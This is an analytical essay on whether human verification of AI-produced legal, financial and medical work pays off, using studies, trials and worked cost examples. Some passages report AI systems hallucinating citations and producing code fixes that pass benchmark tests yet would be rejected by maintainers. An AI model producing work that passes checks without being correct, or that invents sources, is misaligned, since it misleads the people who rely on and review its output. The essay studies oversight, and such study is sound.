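In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They argue that producing work with AI quickly gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while verifying that work gets cheaper much more slowly because it takes human time. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

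In their model, AI output adds to useful production only to the extent that people can verify it:

useful routine work = human work + verifiable share × AI work

If AI produces ten times as much and people can check no more than before, the share they can check falls to a tenth of what it was, and the amount of useful work stays the same. At the GDPval figure of 109 minutes per output, a person can review about four outputs in an eight-hour day, however many the AI produces.

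Catalini and colleagues' argument assumes, among other things, that unverified work adds nothing useful and does hidden damage. That is too pessimistic for an AI that is nearly always right, since most of its unchecked outputs would be good. The argument is stronger when the firm that skips the check doesn't bear the losses from errors, because it may then profit from unverified work that does more harm than good overall.

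Another assumption is that people become good at verifying by doing routine work themselves. If AI takes over the work of junior staff, fewer of them will become experts who can check its output, and verification could become more expensive over time. The model also treats AI as a complete substitute for people in measurable work.

Catalini and colleagues answer the objection that AI could do the verifying too by arguing that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, so its approval would create false confidence. Their definition of verification also partly protects their conclusion. Once a check can be measured, as when software passes an automated test, they count it as production, so by definition only the checks that need a person still count as verification. Evidence is needed to show how much checking that leaves and whether the amount is shrinking.

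Programming has some of the best automated checks, but they do not yet replace human reviewers. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the people who maintain the software would have rejected many AI-written fixes that passed the tests in a well-known programming benchmark. The tests made the opposite mistake much less often, rejecting a valid fix for only one of the 27 problems in a smaller sample. Reviewers therefore have good reason to send back work that fails the tests, but less reason to skip reviewing work that passes.

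For other professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues trained an AI grader to choose the better of two versions of a task. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with each other. But choosing the better version is a different skill from finding a wrong figure in a spreadsheet. The researchers do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

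Telling GPT-5 to check its files for errors before handing them over, along with some technical changes, had a clearer benefit. These changes reduced serious formatting errors in slides from 86% to 64% and raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. If review took as long as before, a five-point gain would raise the expert's speed-up only from 1.12 to about 1.19.

Automation could save more time by shortening the human check. In the default-judgment experiment, the assistant that cited relevant passages cut people's time by up to 34%. A cut of that size would reduce the 110-minute review to about 73 minutes and raise the ceiling from 3.6 to 5.5.

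An automated check can be worth using even if it misses some errors that a person would have caught. Suppose it halves review time to 55 minutes per output but lets through one more error per 100 outputs. It then saves 5,500 minutes of review for each extra error, so it is worth using unless an escaped error creates more than about 92 hours of work.

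## Does verifying AI-drafted legal and financial work cost less than producing it?

Verifying AI-drafted work usually costs much less than producing it when the reviewer can compare each statement with a record, such as a court decision or a company's accounts. It can cost nearly as much when the reviewer has to search for something the AI left out, or judge an assumption that can't be checked against records. The GDPval averages of 109 minutes for review and 404 minutes for doing the work by hand don't separate these cases.

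### The verification-value paradox

Lawyers often gain almost nothing from AI once they have checked its work, according to *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) by Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland. Yuvaraj defines the net value of AI as what it saves minus the cost of verifying its output. Like the GDPval speed-ups, this measure compares using AI and checking its output with doing the work by hand.

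He starts by arguing that a generative model learns patterns in text without learning whether the underlying facts are true, so anything it writes may be false. As evidence, he cites a finding that AI tools made for law firms hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reported those rates, now more than two years old, for research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

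A lawyer also can't see how the model got from her question to its answer. *The paradox of the value of verification* (Ramirez, 2025) says this makes the answer harder to check.

Lawyers owe duties of honesty and integrity, must not mislead a court, and answer for everything they submit. Yuvaraj argues that they must therefore verify AI output exhaustively. He concludes that any increase in efficiency brings a matching increase in the cost of verification, so the net value of AI is often negligible.

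Yuvaraj himself calls this a hypothesis. The main reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, objects that he has no new measurements and relies on dated studies of hallucination. Lawyers already verify the work of junior colleagues, and a firm can use AI for some parts of a case even if it is useless for others. A reader of the critique responded that a lawyer may spend a long time looking for an invented case before concluding that it doesn't exist. That seems overstated for most citations, since a search by volume and page usually shows quickly whether the case exists.

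In Law Journal Newsletters, Leigh Vickery of Level Legal describes verification as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. But the stakes of a task don't always match the difficulty of checking it. An error in the account number on a large payment could be disastrous, but checking the number takes seconds.

Yuvaraj's conclusion also doesn't follow from greater efficiency alone. If checking a draft takes two hours, it still takes two hours when a faster model cuts the drafting time from an hour to a minute. He expects the cost to rise because people who trust AI more will use it where mistakes cost clients more. That justifies longer checks, but not proportionally longer ones. In Lijo's example, making a missed error ten times as costly adds only about 12 minutes to the optimal checking time.

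### Does the duty to verify weaken as AI improves?

A falling error rate weakens the part of Yuvaraj's argument that concerns detachment from fact. Models may still learn patterns instead of facts, but this harms a client only when the output is wrong. A more accurate model can still be just as opaque. Opacity matters little for a citation, which a lawyer checks by opening the case, but it matters more for advice, where she may want to know how the model reached its conclusion.

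The lawyer's duties to the court also stay the same, but the amount of checking they require may change. *From Process to Evidence* explains that the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, an advisory ethics opinion issued in 2024, ties the amount of verification to the tool and the task. A lawyer may verify less if earlier testing of the tool gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

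Under the opinion, better AI can therefore reduce the work of verification, but a lawyer needs evidence about the same tool doing the same kind of task. A tool that summarises short documents well may fail when it drafts arguments from long ones, and its supplier may change the model after the lawyer has tested it.

New York has a stricter model rule for court filings, which judges there have been able to adopt since June 2026. Under it, anyone filing AI-assisted work must "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases or statutes. By signing the filing, they certify that they did this review. The rule makes no exception for accurate tools, so a filer would have to do the same check whether the AI invented one citation in a million or one in ten.

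A policy requiring verification doesn't ensure that it happens. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing hallucinations and had to attend training courses on AI. *From Process to Evidence* criticises the policy for not specifying how much verification the tool and task required. That criticism is reasonable for legal analysis, but lawyers should simply look up every citation.

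### Options when verification is expensive

A lawyer who finds verification too costly has five options, according to *From Process to Evidence*:

- Decline the task.
- Do the task without the AI tool.
- Divide the task, and use the tool only for parts where she knows how well it performs and can check the output.
- Verify everything, even if that means redoing the work.
- Verify what she can, accept the remaining risk and certify the filing.

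A lawyer who only partly verifies an AI draft may still be exposed to liability, and she is not allowed to rely on the tool without any review. Dividing the task looks most promising. For example, she could search for authorities herself and let the AI draft the statement of facts from documents she knows well. If verifying the draft means redoing the work, she would save time by not using the AI, although comparing two independent versions might reveal errors in either.

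### Timed trials

*From Process to Evidence* cites a 2026 survey in which 83% of in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their spending on AI was working. Several randomised trials, mostly with law students, have measured both time and quality.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* comes close to comparing the time needed to verify an answer with the time needed to produce one. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review debt-collection cases with or without the AI's cited recommendations. Students without AI took about 49 seconds to find the answer for each legal requirement. Those with AI took about 37 seconds, or about three quarters as long, including any time they spent checking its advice.

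The researchers graded the students' decisions against labels agreed by at least two of three trained assistants. The results differed between requirements:

| What the students had to establish | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% |
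| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 24% |
| Every sale of the debt to a new owner | 88% | 93% | 18% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 7% |

Students saved the most time when they would otherwise have had to search many pages for a particular fact. Tracing the sales of a debt takes more reasoning, and the evidence of the debtor's agreement is usually in one place. The time savings on those two requirements could have been due to chance.

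Checking can also seem quick because people do it badly. The Los Angeles court where the cases came from spends an average of four minutes on each, while the research assistants who labelled them took 14.1. The court had granted all 92 requests for default judgment in one sample, but the researchers found that six had defects serious enough to rule out judgment.

Other trials timed whole assignments, including any checking the students chose to do. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested GPT-4 on realistic legal tasks and graded the results blind. Students worked much faster with AI, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. AI saved fast and slow students roughly the same amount of time, so it cut a larger share of the fast students' hours.

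*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two tools from 2024, Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, and OpenAI's o1-preview. Both improved the quality of students' work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of six tasks. But o1-preview introduced new hallucinations, according to AI World (2026), while students using Vincent AI produced about as many as those without AI. The hallucinations from o1-preview remained after any checking the students did. A lawyer would need extra time to remove them before filing, so the productivity gains from o1-preview would probably be smaller for fully verified work.

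In another trial, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, about 100 law students summarised a legal rule with or without AI. Those with AI did 50% to 70% better and finished sooner. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* reports that the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had up to 75 minutes and worked only from five documents they were given. They could check any statement against those documents and did not have to search for missing cases, which makes verification much easier than in ordinary research. When all the students later had 20 minutes to revise a different memo with AI, some made strong memos worse.

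How the AI presents its answer affects how much time it saves. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* cites an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students reading legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, but AI summaries saved no time. Highlighting directs the reader to the original words, whereas a careful reader has to check a summary against the complaint.

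These trials did not include accountants or financial analysts, so their results may not apply to a reconciliation or a valuation model.

### Thirty citations and a missing case

Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to research and write a brief without AI. An AI drafts it in a few minutes, with 30 citations. For each citation, the lawyer needs four minutes to open the case, confirm the quotation and read enough to see whether it supports the point. Checking all 30 takes two hours, so the AI draft saves her nearly eight hours, minus the time she spends reviewing the argument itself.

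LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives a similar example with a very different result. The research takes ten hours by hand. The AI's answer has 25 citations, and checking them could take eight hours or more, which is at least 19 minutes each. Neither estimate is a measurement. At 20 minutes each, checking 30 citations would take the full ten hours. Yuvaraj's conclusion is therefore plausible if the lawyer has to read every case in full, but not if she only needs to read the relevant passages.

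The two-hour citation check can't reveal an important case that the AI missed. If she spent another six hours repeating the research to look for one, checking would take eight hours in total, and the AI would save her at most two of the original ten.

Whether to repeat the research depends on how likely the AI is to have missed something. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it missed an important case, and that new research would find the case 80% of the time. Spending six hours on each brief would then correct one omission in every 25 briefs, which would be worthwhile only if correcting it were worth more than 150 hours of work. The same calculation applies to a junior lawyer's research, which a supervisor would repeat only if she had reason to doubt it.

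Checking the 30 citations also becomes harder to justify on cost as AI improves, because it still takes two hours even when there are fewer errors to find. The table assumes that errors are independent and that the check finds them all.

| Citations that are wrong | Briefs with at least one wrong citation | Loss per faulty brief at which the check breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 8 hours of work |
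| 0.1% | 3% | 68 hours |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 670 hours |

A fine or a lost motion could easily cost more than 68 hours of work. If only one citation in 10,000 were wrong, the check would be worth the time only where a faulty brief could do serious damage. New York's model rule would still require the lawyer to confirm that every cited case exists.

### Comparing tasks

Most professional work has some parts that are easy to check and some that are not. The last column of this table gives rough judgements based on what each check involves, not measured times.

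| Task | What the reviewer has to do | Cost of checking compared with producing |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations | Open each case and compare it with the brief | Much lower |
| Contract review | Read the clauses the AI flagged, then look for any it missed | Much lower for flagged clauses, similar for missed ones |
| Research memo | Check the citations, then look for missing authorities | Much lower for citations, similar for omissions |
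| Legal advice | Decide whether the conclusion suits the client | Similar, unless she already knows the client and the law |
| Figures from company filings | Compare each figure, period and unit with the filing | Much lower |
| Reconciliation | Test the totals and examine the unmatched items | Much lower |
| Valuation model | Check the inputs and formulas, then judge the assumptions | Much lower for formulas, similar for assumptions |
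| Forecast | Check the data and method, then form her own view | Similar |

Most of the work in contract review is reading, so a lawyer looking for a dangerous clause that the AI missed has to read the contract much as she would have without AI. She does know when she has finished, unlike someone looking for a legal case that the AI missed.

A reconciliation matches two sets of records, such as invoices and payments. Software can instantly confirm that the totals agree, but they may agree even when the AI has matched a payment to the wrong invoice, so the reviewer also has to check some of the individual matches.

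A company valuation can be calculated correctly and still be wrong because it assumes the wrong growth rate. One simple method is to divide next year's cash flow by the discount rate minus the growth rate. With a cash flow of $10 million and a discount rate of 9%, a company is worth about $167 million if growth is 3% and $200 million if it is 4%. A reviewer can confirm either calculation in a minute, but deciding between 3% and 4% may require redoing most of the research that went into the model.

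Nobody can check a forecast against the result until the period it covers is over. An employer can compare many of an AI's past forecasts with what happened, but a reviewer can't use that comparison to correct today's forecast. She could make her own, but that costs about as much as not using the AI.

### Critical errors in financial documents

Figures copied from documents are quick to check, but a small mistake in one can be serious. In an example from *FinCriticalED* (2025), a test of how accurately AI reads financial documents, a model read 21,429,000 as 21,829,000. That one wrong digit made the amount 400,000 too high. The expert who found this error and a wrong interest rate still thought the model had performed well overall.

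Lonkar proposes counting such errors separately, so that good results elsewhere can't hide them. Before testing, a firm would sort the fields in its documents into five classes, from cosmetic to legally critical. It would then measure the share of critical fields that the AI left out, got wrong, linked to the wrong company or could not support from the document. If the error rate might exceed the firm's limit for any type of critical field, such as amounts or account identifiers, the AI would not qualify to process documents without review, whatever its average score.

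The share of documents people can review is another limit. Suppose a firm's reviewers have time for 20% of its invoices, but the AI meets the limits on critical errors only if they check the 35% it is least certain about. No confidence threshold would satisfy both requirements, so under Lonkar's rules the firm could not automate the work, nor could it relax the threshold after seeing the test results. These percentages are hypothetical, because Lonkar measured neither critical errors nor review shares.

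Automatic arithmetic checks can show reviewers where to look. In one of Lonkar's invented bank statements, the software reads a payroll payment of 480,000 as money coming in. The running balance no longer adds up, so the software sends the statement to a reviewer with an image of the relevant line. The reviewer can correct the error without checking the rest.

### Would an auditor's sampling work for AI drafts?

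Auditors check a sample of the transactions in a company's accounts rather than all of them. They first decide how large a misstatement would have to be to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts, a threshold called materiality. They then set a somewhat lower limit for their tests and make the sample large enough that they are unlikely to miss a misstatement of that size.

Auditors often pick individual dollars at random and examine the invoice or payment each belongs to. Large invoices contain more dollars, so they are more likely to be picked. Suppose a company says that customers owe it $10 million, and the auditor can tolerate an overstatement of $500,000, or 5%. If 5% of those dollars were not genuine, the chance that 60 random dollars would all be genuine would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. If all 60 prove genuine, she can be about 95% confident that the overstatement is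 below $500,000. If she could tolerate only $100,000, she would need a sample of about 300.

The method should work reasonably well for a large batch of similar AI outputs, such as figures from 5,000 invoices. The firm would still have to allow for errors that occur together, as when an AI misreads one supplier's template. In some fields, such as account numbers, no error is acceptable, however small the amount, because one wrong digit may send the payment to a stranger.

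Checking a random sample of citations works badly for a single legal brief. Small errors in a company's accounts may not matter, but one invented case can discredit a brief even if its other 29 citations are real. A lawyer who checks ten of the 30 at random has only a one-in-three chance of finding the invented one.

A firm that uses the same AI tool to draft hundreds of similar briefs can check a random sample of them in full and estimate how often the tool makes mistakes. That estimate could give its lawyers the "reasonable basis" that Opinion 512 requires for less verification. *From Process to Evidence* argues that statistical methods don't apply to AI drafts at all, because each draft is a particular piece of writing and not a sample from a larger set. This is right about certifying a particular brief, but too strong as a general rule.

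Auditors also have a method for finding omissions. Sampling by value can't detect them, because an invoice missing from the accounts adds no dollars to the total being sampled. The auditor can instead start from another record, such as a list of deliveries, and check that each delivery led to an invoice. A lawyer could take the leading cases from a textbook and check that the brief addresses each relevant one. This would take much less time than repeating the research, but it would miss any case the textbook leaves out.

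## Does AI with a human reviewer do better than AI alone?

When an AI is more accurate than the people working with it, the two together usually do worse than the AI alone. That was the average result in experiments up to 2023, and more recent experiments with generative AI fit the same pattern. But in most of these experiments, people saw the AI's answer while making their own decision and often had nothing to check it against, so the results are weak evidence about whether a lawyer improves a finished brief by looking up every citation.

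### Experiments up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. Because the experiments used different scores, the paper converted every difference into standard deviations, a measure called Hedges' g. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is medium.

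People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. That average mixes two opposite results:

| Which was better alone | Result of combining them, compared with the better one |
|---|---|
| People | 0.46 better |
| AI | 0.54 worse |

An employer deciding whether to keep a reviewer needs to know how AI with a reviewer compares with AI alone. The bottom row shows this, but the overall loss of 0.23 does not, because it is measured against whichever did better alone, and in some experiments that was the person.

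One set of experiments shows how much can depend on the people. Participants saw an item together with an AI's prediction and then gave their own answer:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% right | 55% right | 69% right |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% right | 81% right | 90% right |

The AI was wrong 27% of the time in both tasks, so its error rate can't explain the difference. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90% on the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors (63%). On the hotel reviews, they must have replaced at least four of every 73 correct answers with wrong ones, and more if they also corrected some errors.

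In the bird study, people clearly improved on the AI's results, but they were better than the AI to begin with. It is harder for an employer to know whether human reviewers will help when they are no better than the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. This is plausible for the two tasks above, but it may not help an employer choose between individual reviewers. In the study of 227 radiologists, accuracy without AI did not reliably predict who benefited from using AI.

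### Later experiments with generative AI

Most of the AI in the earlier experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. By October 26, 2026, the agents had included 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

The results had changed little. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. This loss is larger than the earlier 0.23, but the margins of error overlap, and it falls to 0.20 when outlying experiments are excluded. So there is no good evidence that people have become better or worse at working with AI.

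In the new analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, relative both to people alone and to whichever of the two did better alone. The earlier analysis included only three experiments that had fixed such a division in advance, too few to show an effect. Some of the loss may arise because the person and the AI answer the same question and the person then has to choose between the answers. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that experiments with divided tasks may also differ in other ways.

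The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so they may have missed some errors. They also included only peer-reviewed experiments, and because peer review takes time, few of these can have tested the newest models.

### The argument for AI without physicians

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an article in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla drew a strong conclusion from this kind of evidence. Their argument has two premises:

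1. Generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.

So once AI is consistently better than physicians, a physician who tries to correct its errors will probably make care worse. The authors expect AI this good to be ready for some clinical work, and maybe much of it, by 2030.

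Two of the four authors have money at stake. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online company that treats patients with AI, and that Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai Health and OpenAI. These interests are a reason to check which studies they chose, though they don't make the argument wrong.

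For the first premise, they cite a study of 159 simulated consultations, in which physician graders approved of how a Google system drew out patients' complaints in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for physicians. They also cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, while twenty physicians did so in 16% of a subset of those cases. In a third study, a Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases about four times as accurately as physicians, but the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. That restriction is fair for testing memory and reasoning, but a reviewer at work can look things up.

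In one example from real treatment, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care. The gap may partly reflect how often doses were reconsidered, not just how good each decision was.

The first premise is also weaker than the argument requires. The second premise applies only to an AI that is "consistently superior" to physicians, not to one that merely rivals them. The paper acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations, that a few studies since 2024 found physicians as good as AI or better, and that AI can still behave unpredictably under adversarial testing.

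### Does a better AI always do best alone?

The second premise held on average in the experiments up to 2023, at least 20 of which were in medicine. It isn't necessarily true, because a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still improve its results if she intervenes only when she is very likely to be right.

The results behind this average also varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that about 98% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or people doing small paid tasks online. A hospital can't assume that its reviewers would do as badly as the average participant.

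Emanuel and colleagues also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which, according to Medical Economics, found that physicians with AI did not outperform AI alone. This supports a weaker claim than the second premise. If adding a physician makes no difference to accuracy, it wastes her time but doesn't harm patients.

Chess is weaker evidence against human review than it first appears. An unaided person last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had overtaken even the best teams of people and computers. If those teams were still ahead in 2005, as the dates suggest, then for a time a person could still improve a computer's play even though computers consistently beat people. The same could happen in medicine for some years. Chess also favours the computer because both players can see the whole board, whereas a doctor may know things about a patient that the AI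 does not.

Physicians who review an AI's work may do harm for two reasons. The first is algorithm aversion, a tendency to override algorithms even after hearing that they are more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The second is that physicians may lose skills they no longer practise, as has happened to endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.

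Aversion and lost skill would both reduce the value of review. Aversion raises the false override rate, which an employer could counter by requiring evidence for every change. Lost skill lowers the catch rate, which is harder to repair. As AI improves, there is less room for either, so the second premise is likely to become more accurate, at least for judgements where the reviewer has no better information than the AI.

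### A study of 461 real visits

The most relevant study of real patients is *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025). It covers 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic, in June and July 2024. Patients first answered about 25 questions in a chat. An AI made by K Health then used their answers and medical records to suggest a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician saw the patient by video and made the final decisions.

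The AI and the physician differed on at least one of these points in 43% of visits. Four experienced physicians graded all of those visits and a sample of the rest, with at least two of them grading each visit. After weighting to represent all 461 visits, the grades were:

| Grade | AI's advice | Physicians' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
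| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The graders scored the AI higher in 21% of visits and the physician higher in 11%. So when they scored the two differently, they favored the physician about a third of the time.

The physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's advice, and the researchers do not know whether or how often the physicians did so. This result would be strong evidence against review if they had read the advice and rejected it. If most never looked, the study compares AI with physicians working alone, which bears on the first premise of the *JAMA* argument but not the second.

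The grading may also have favoured the AI. The graders could tell which recommendations came from it. K Health paid for the study and employed some of the people who worked on the data and the grading. An "optimal" decision had to follow clinical guidelines, and the AI had guideline-based rules built in. The researchers did not track whether the patients recovered.

The AI gave no full recommendation in 133 of the 639 otherwise suitable visits with complete records, because it could not determine whether the patient needed an emergency department. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that this was about a fifth of visits, even though the study had already selected simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary. Someone would still have had to treat those patients, so the results can't show how a clinic without physicians would perform.

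The graders explained their scores for 111 visits in which the AI and the physician differed in quality and at least one was inadequate or worse. The AI did better in 71 of these, mostly because the physician had left out a test, treated without enough evidence, departed from guidelines or failed to refer the patient for in-person care.

The physician did better in the other 40. In roughly three in ten of those, she learned information during the video call that was unavailable to the AI, which had finished its recommendations before the call began. Some patients changed their story, for instance by mentioning a recent COVID-19 infection, and in other cases the physician could see that the diagnosis was wrong. A reviewer who saw only the chat and the AI's advice would have missed this information too.

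An attentive reviewer could have caught many of the AI's other mistakes from the record alone. The AI sent young, healthy patients with COVID-19 to the emergency department and once overlooked a history of heart failure. But the reviewer might also have left out a urine test that the AI had correctly recommended, as physicians in the study often did.

### Replies to the *JAMA* article

John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, insists that physicians must stay involved. He asked whether anyone with chest pain would want "to be treated by an LLM" (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). His question appeals to what patients want, which is not evidence about accuracy. The association also represents physicians, who have an obvious interest in staying involved.

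Whyte's objections to the evidence are stronger. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that he criticised the article for relying on simulations and unblinded studies, some of which don't support its thesis. The same report mentions a February 2026 study in *Nature* that found most patients could not communicate effectively with AI models in practice. An AI may do well on a case written up by a clinician but badly when a patient leaves out the main symptom. A physician could help in that situation by asking better questions before the AI answers, but reviewing the finished answer would not uncover the missing symptom.

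Emanuel replied that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that the forecast concerned the next four years. This is a reasonable defence of the forecast, since AI has improved quickly, but it does not answer the objection about simulations. A better score on simulated patients does not establish how an AI would do with real ones.

Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argued in a book that the best care would come from physicians with AI. But he concedes that the human sometimes spoils the result, according to TecnoAndroid. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he introduces a response from Emanuel and Baker-Butler and agrees with them that AI will learn to make sense of messy real cases, which many physicians had considered a human skill. He still disagrees with them, mainly about what physicians offer besides diagnosis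 and choice of treatment. He may well be right, but this leaves the claim about accuracy largely unchallenged.

Some physicians find the article's claim believable. Vinay Prasad calls it "absolutely possible" and points to AI's progress in mathematics and statistics. That progress is a reason to expect more accurate AI, but it isn't evidence about what happens when a physician corrects the AI.

The physician Sumant Ranji makes a different objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Many of the studies cited as evidence that AI outperforms physicians measure steps in care, such as whether a doctor asked the right questions or followed a guideline. Hospitals have learned over decades that better scores on such measures don't always mean healthier patients. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI tool improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment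 plans but did not affect how often treatment failed.

The Kenyan tool supported clinicians, so the trial can't show what AI would achieve alone. But Ranji's point matters for the net value formula because L, the harm from an escaped error, depends on what happens to the patient, not on a panel's grade. An omitted test might do no harm if the patient recovers anyway. By the same standard, someone who wants to keep physicians as reviewers should have to show that their corrections make patients healthier, not just that they improve documentation or grades.

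### Review with access to sources

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person received an AI's input and made the final decision. This resembles review, but the person was usually answering the question herself, and about 85% of the comparisons involved a fixed set of options. A reviewer of finished work can instead approve the output without producing her own answer, and she can open the cited case, compare a figure with the accounts or call the client.

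Access to sources can help reviewers avoid overriding the AI's correct answers as well as catch its errors. Someone judging whether a hotel review is fake can check the AI's answer only against her own impression of the text. A lawyer who has opened a cited case and failed to find the quotation has much better grounds for changing the AI's answer.

Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time and a reviewer corrects 60% of its errors. If she relies on impressions and introduces errors into 2% of correct outputs, accuracy falls from 99% to 97.6%. If she changes an output only when a source contradicts it, and so introduces errors into 0.1% of correct outputs, accuracy rises to 99.5%. She could be much worse than the AI at writing briefs in both cases. The second premise of the *JAMA* argument is therefore a poor guide to errors that a reviewer can confirm by checking a source, although the improvement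 may not be worth her time.

Two experiments described earlier come closer to real review, but their results conflict. When radiologists checked marked mammograms, the share of correct readings rose from 75% to 83%, although the first reader was sometimes another radiologist rather than an AI. When physicians edited AI-written consultation notes, they made the diagnoses worse more often than better, even though they had the full transcript. However, reviewers cannot confirm a diagnosis from a transcript as they can confirm a quotation from a law report. Neither experiment tested reviewers who had trained for the task and learned from feedback which of their past changes were wrong.

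## Which outputs should a person still review?

A person should review an output if it is likely enough to be wrong, or would do enough harm if it were, to justify the reviewer's time and the risk that she spoils correct work. Deming's all-or-none rule, under which employers review either everything or nothing, seldom applies because some AI outputs are recognisably riskier than others.

### Reviewing only the flagged outputs

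In the running example, reviewing everything loses $23.80 per output when the AI errs 1% of the time. Suppose a flag marks 10% of the outputs, and these contain 70% of the errors. For 1,000 outputs, the results are:

| | Outputs | Errors | Error rate | Net value per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 7 | 7% | +$13.40 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 3 | 0.33% | −$27.93 |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | −$23.80 |

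Reviewing only the flagged outputs gains $1,340 and raises accuracy from 99.0% to 99.2%. Reviewing all 1,000 would lose $23,800 and lower accuracy to 97.6%. When only flagged outputs are reviewed, though, nobody checks the rest, which contain three errors.

A flag is useful only if more than 4.8% of the outputs it marks are wrong, which is the break-even rate here. If it marks 10% of outputs, these must contain at least 48% of the errors. This requirement gets harder to meet as the AI improves. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.5% and the flag worked as well as before, only 3.5% of flagged outputs would be wrong, and the firm would lose $8.30 per review. It would then have to flag fewer outputs and choose them better.

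The example also assumes that the reviewer performs equally well on both groups. She may be more alert when one output in 14 is wrong, but the flagged outputs may be the ones she finds hardest.

### The AI's stated confidence

The easiest way to choose which outputs to review is by the AI's own confidence. The AI outputs a confidence percentage with each answer, and a person reviews the answers below some threshold. The percentages must usually be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, but they don't have to be accurate.

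*READY or Not* tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the AI searched a patient's records to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers wanted at least 76% of the verdicts to be right after review. They set a confidence threshold for each system on half the cases and tested it on the other half.

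GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet the target, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its errors. Given one right and one wrong verdict, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% expected by chance.

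No clinician reviewed these cases. The researchers instead assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right, which looks optimistic given how many errors reviewers miss in other experiments. GPT-5.4's threshold would have failed the test if that share had been below about 80%, and Sonnet 5's would have failed below about 68%.

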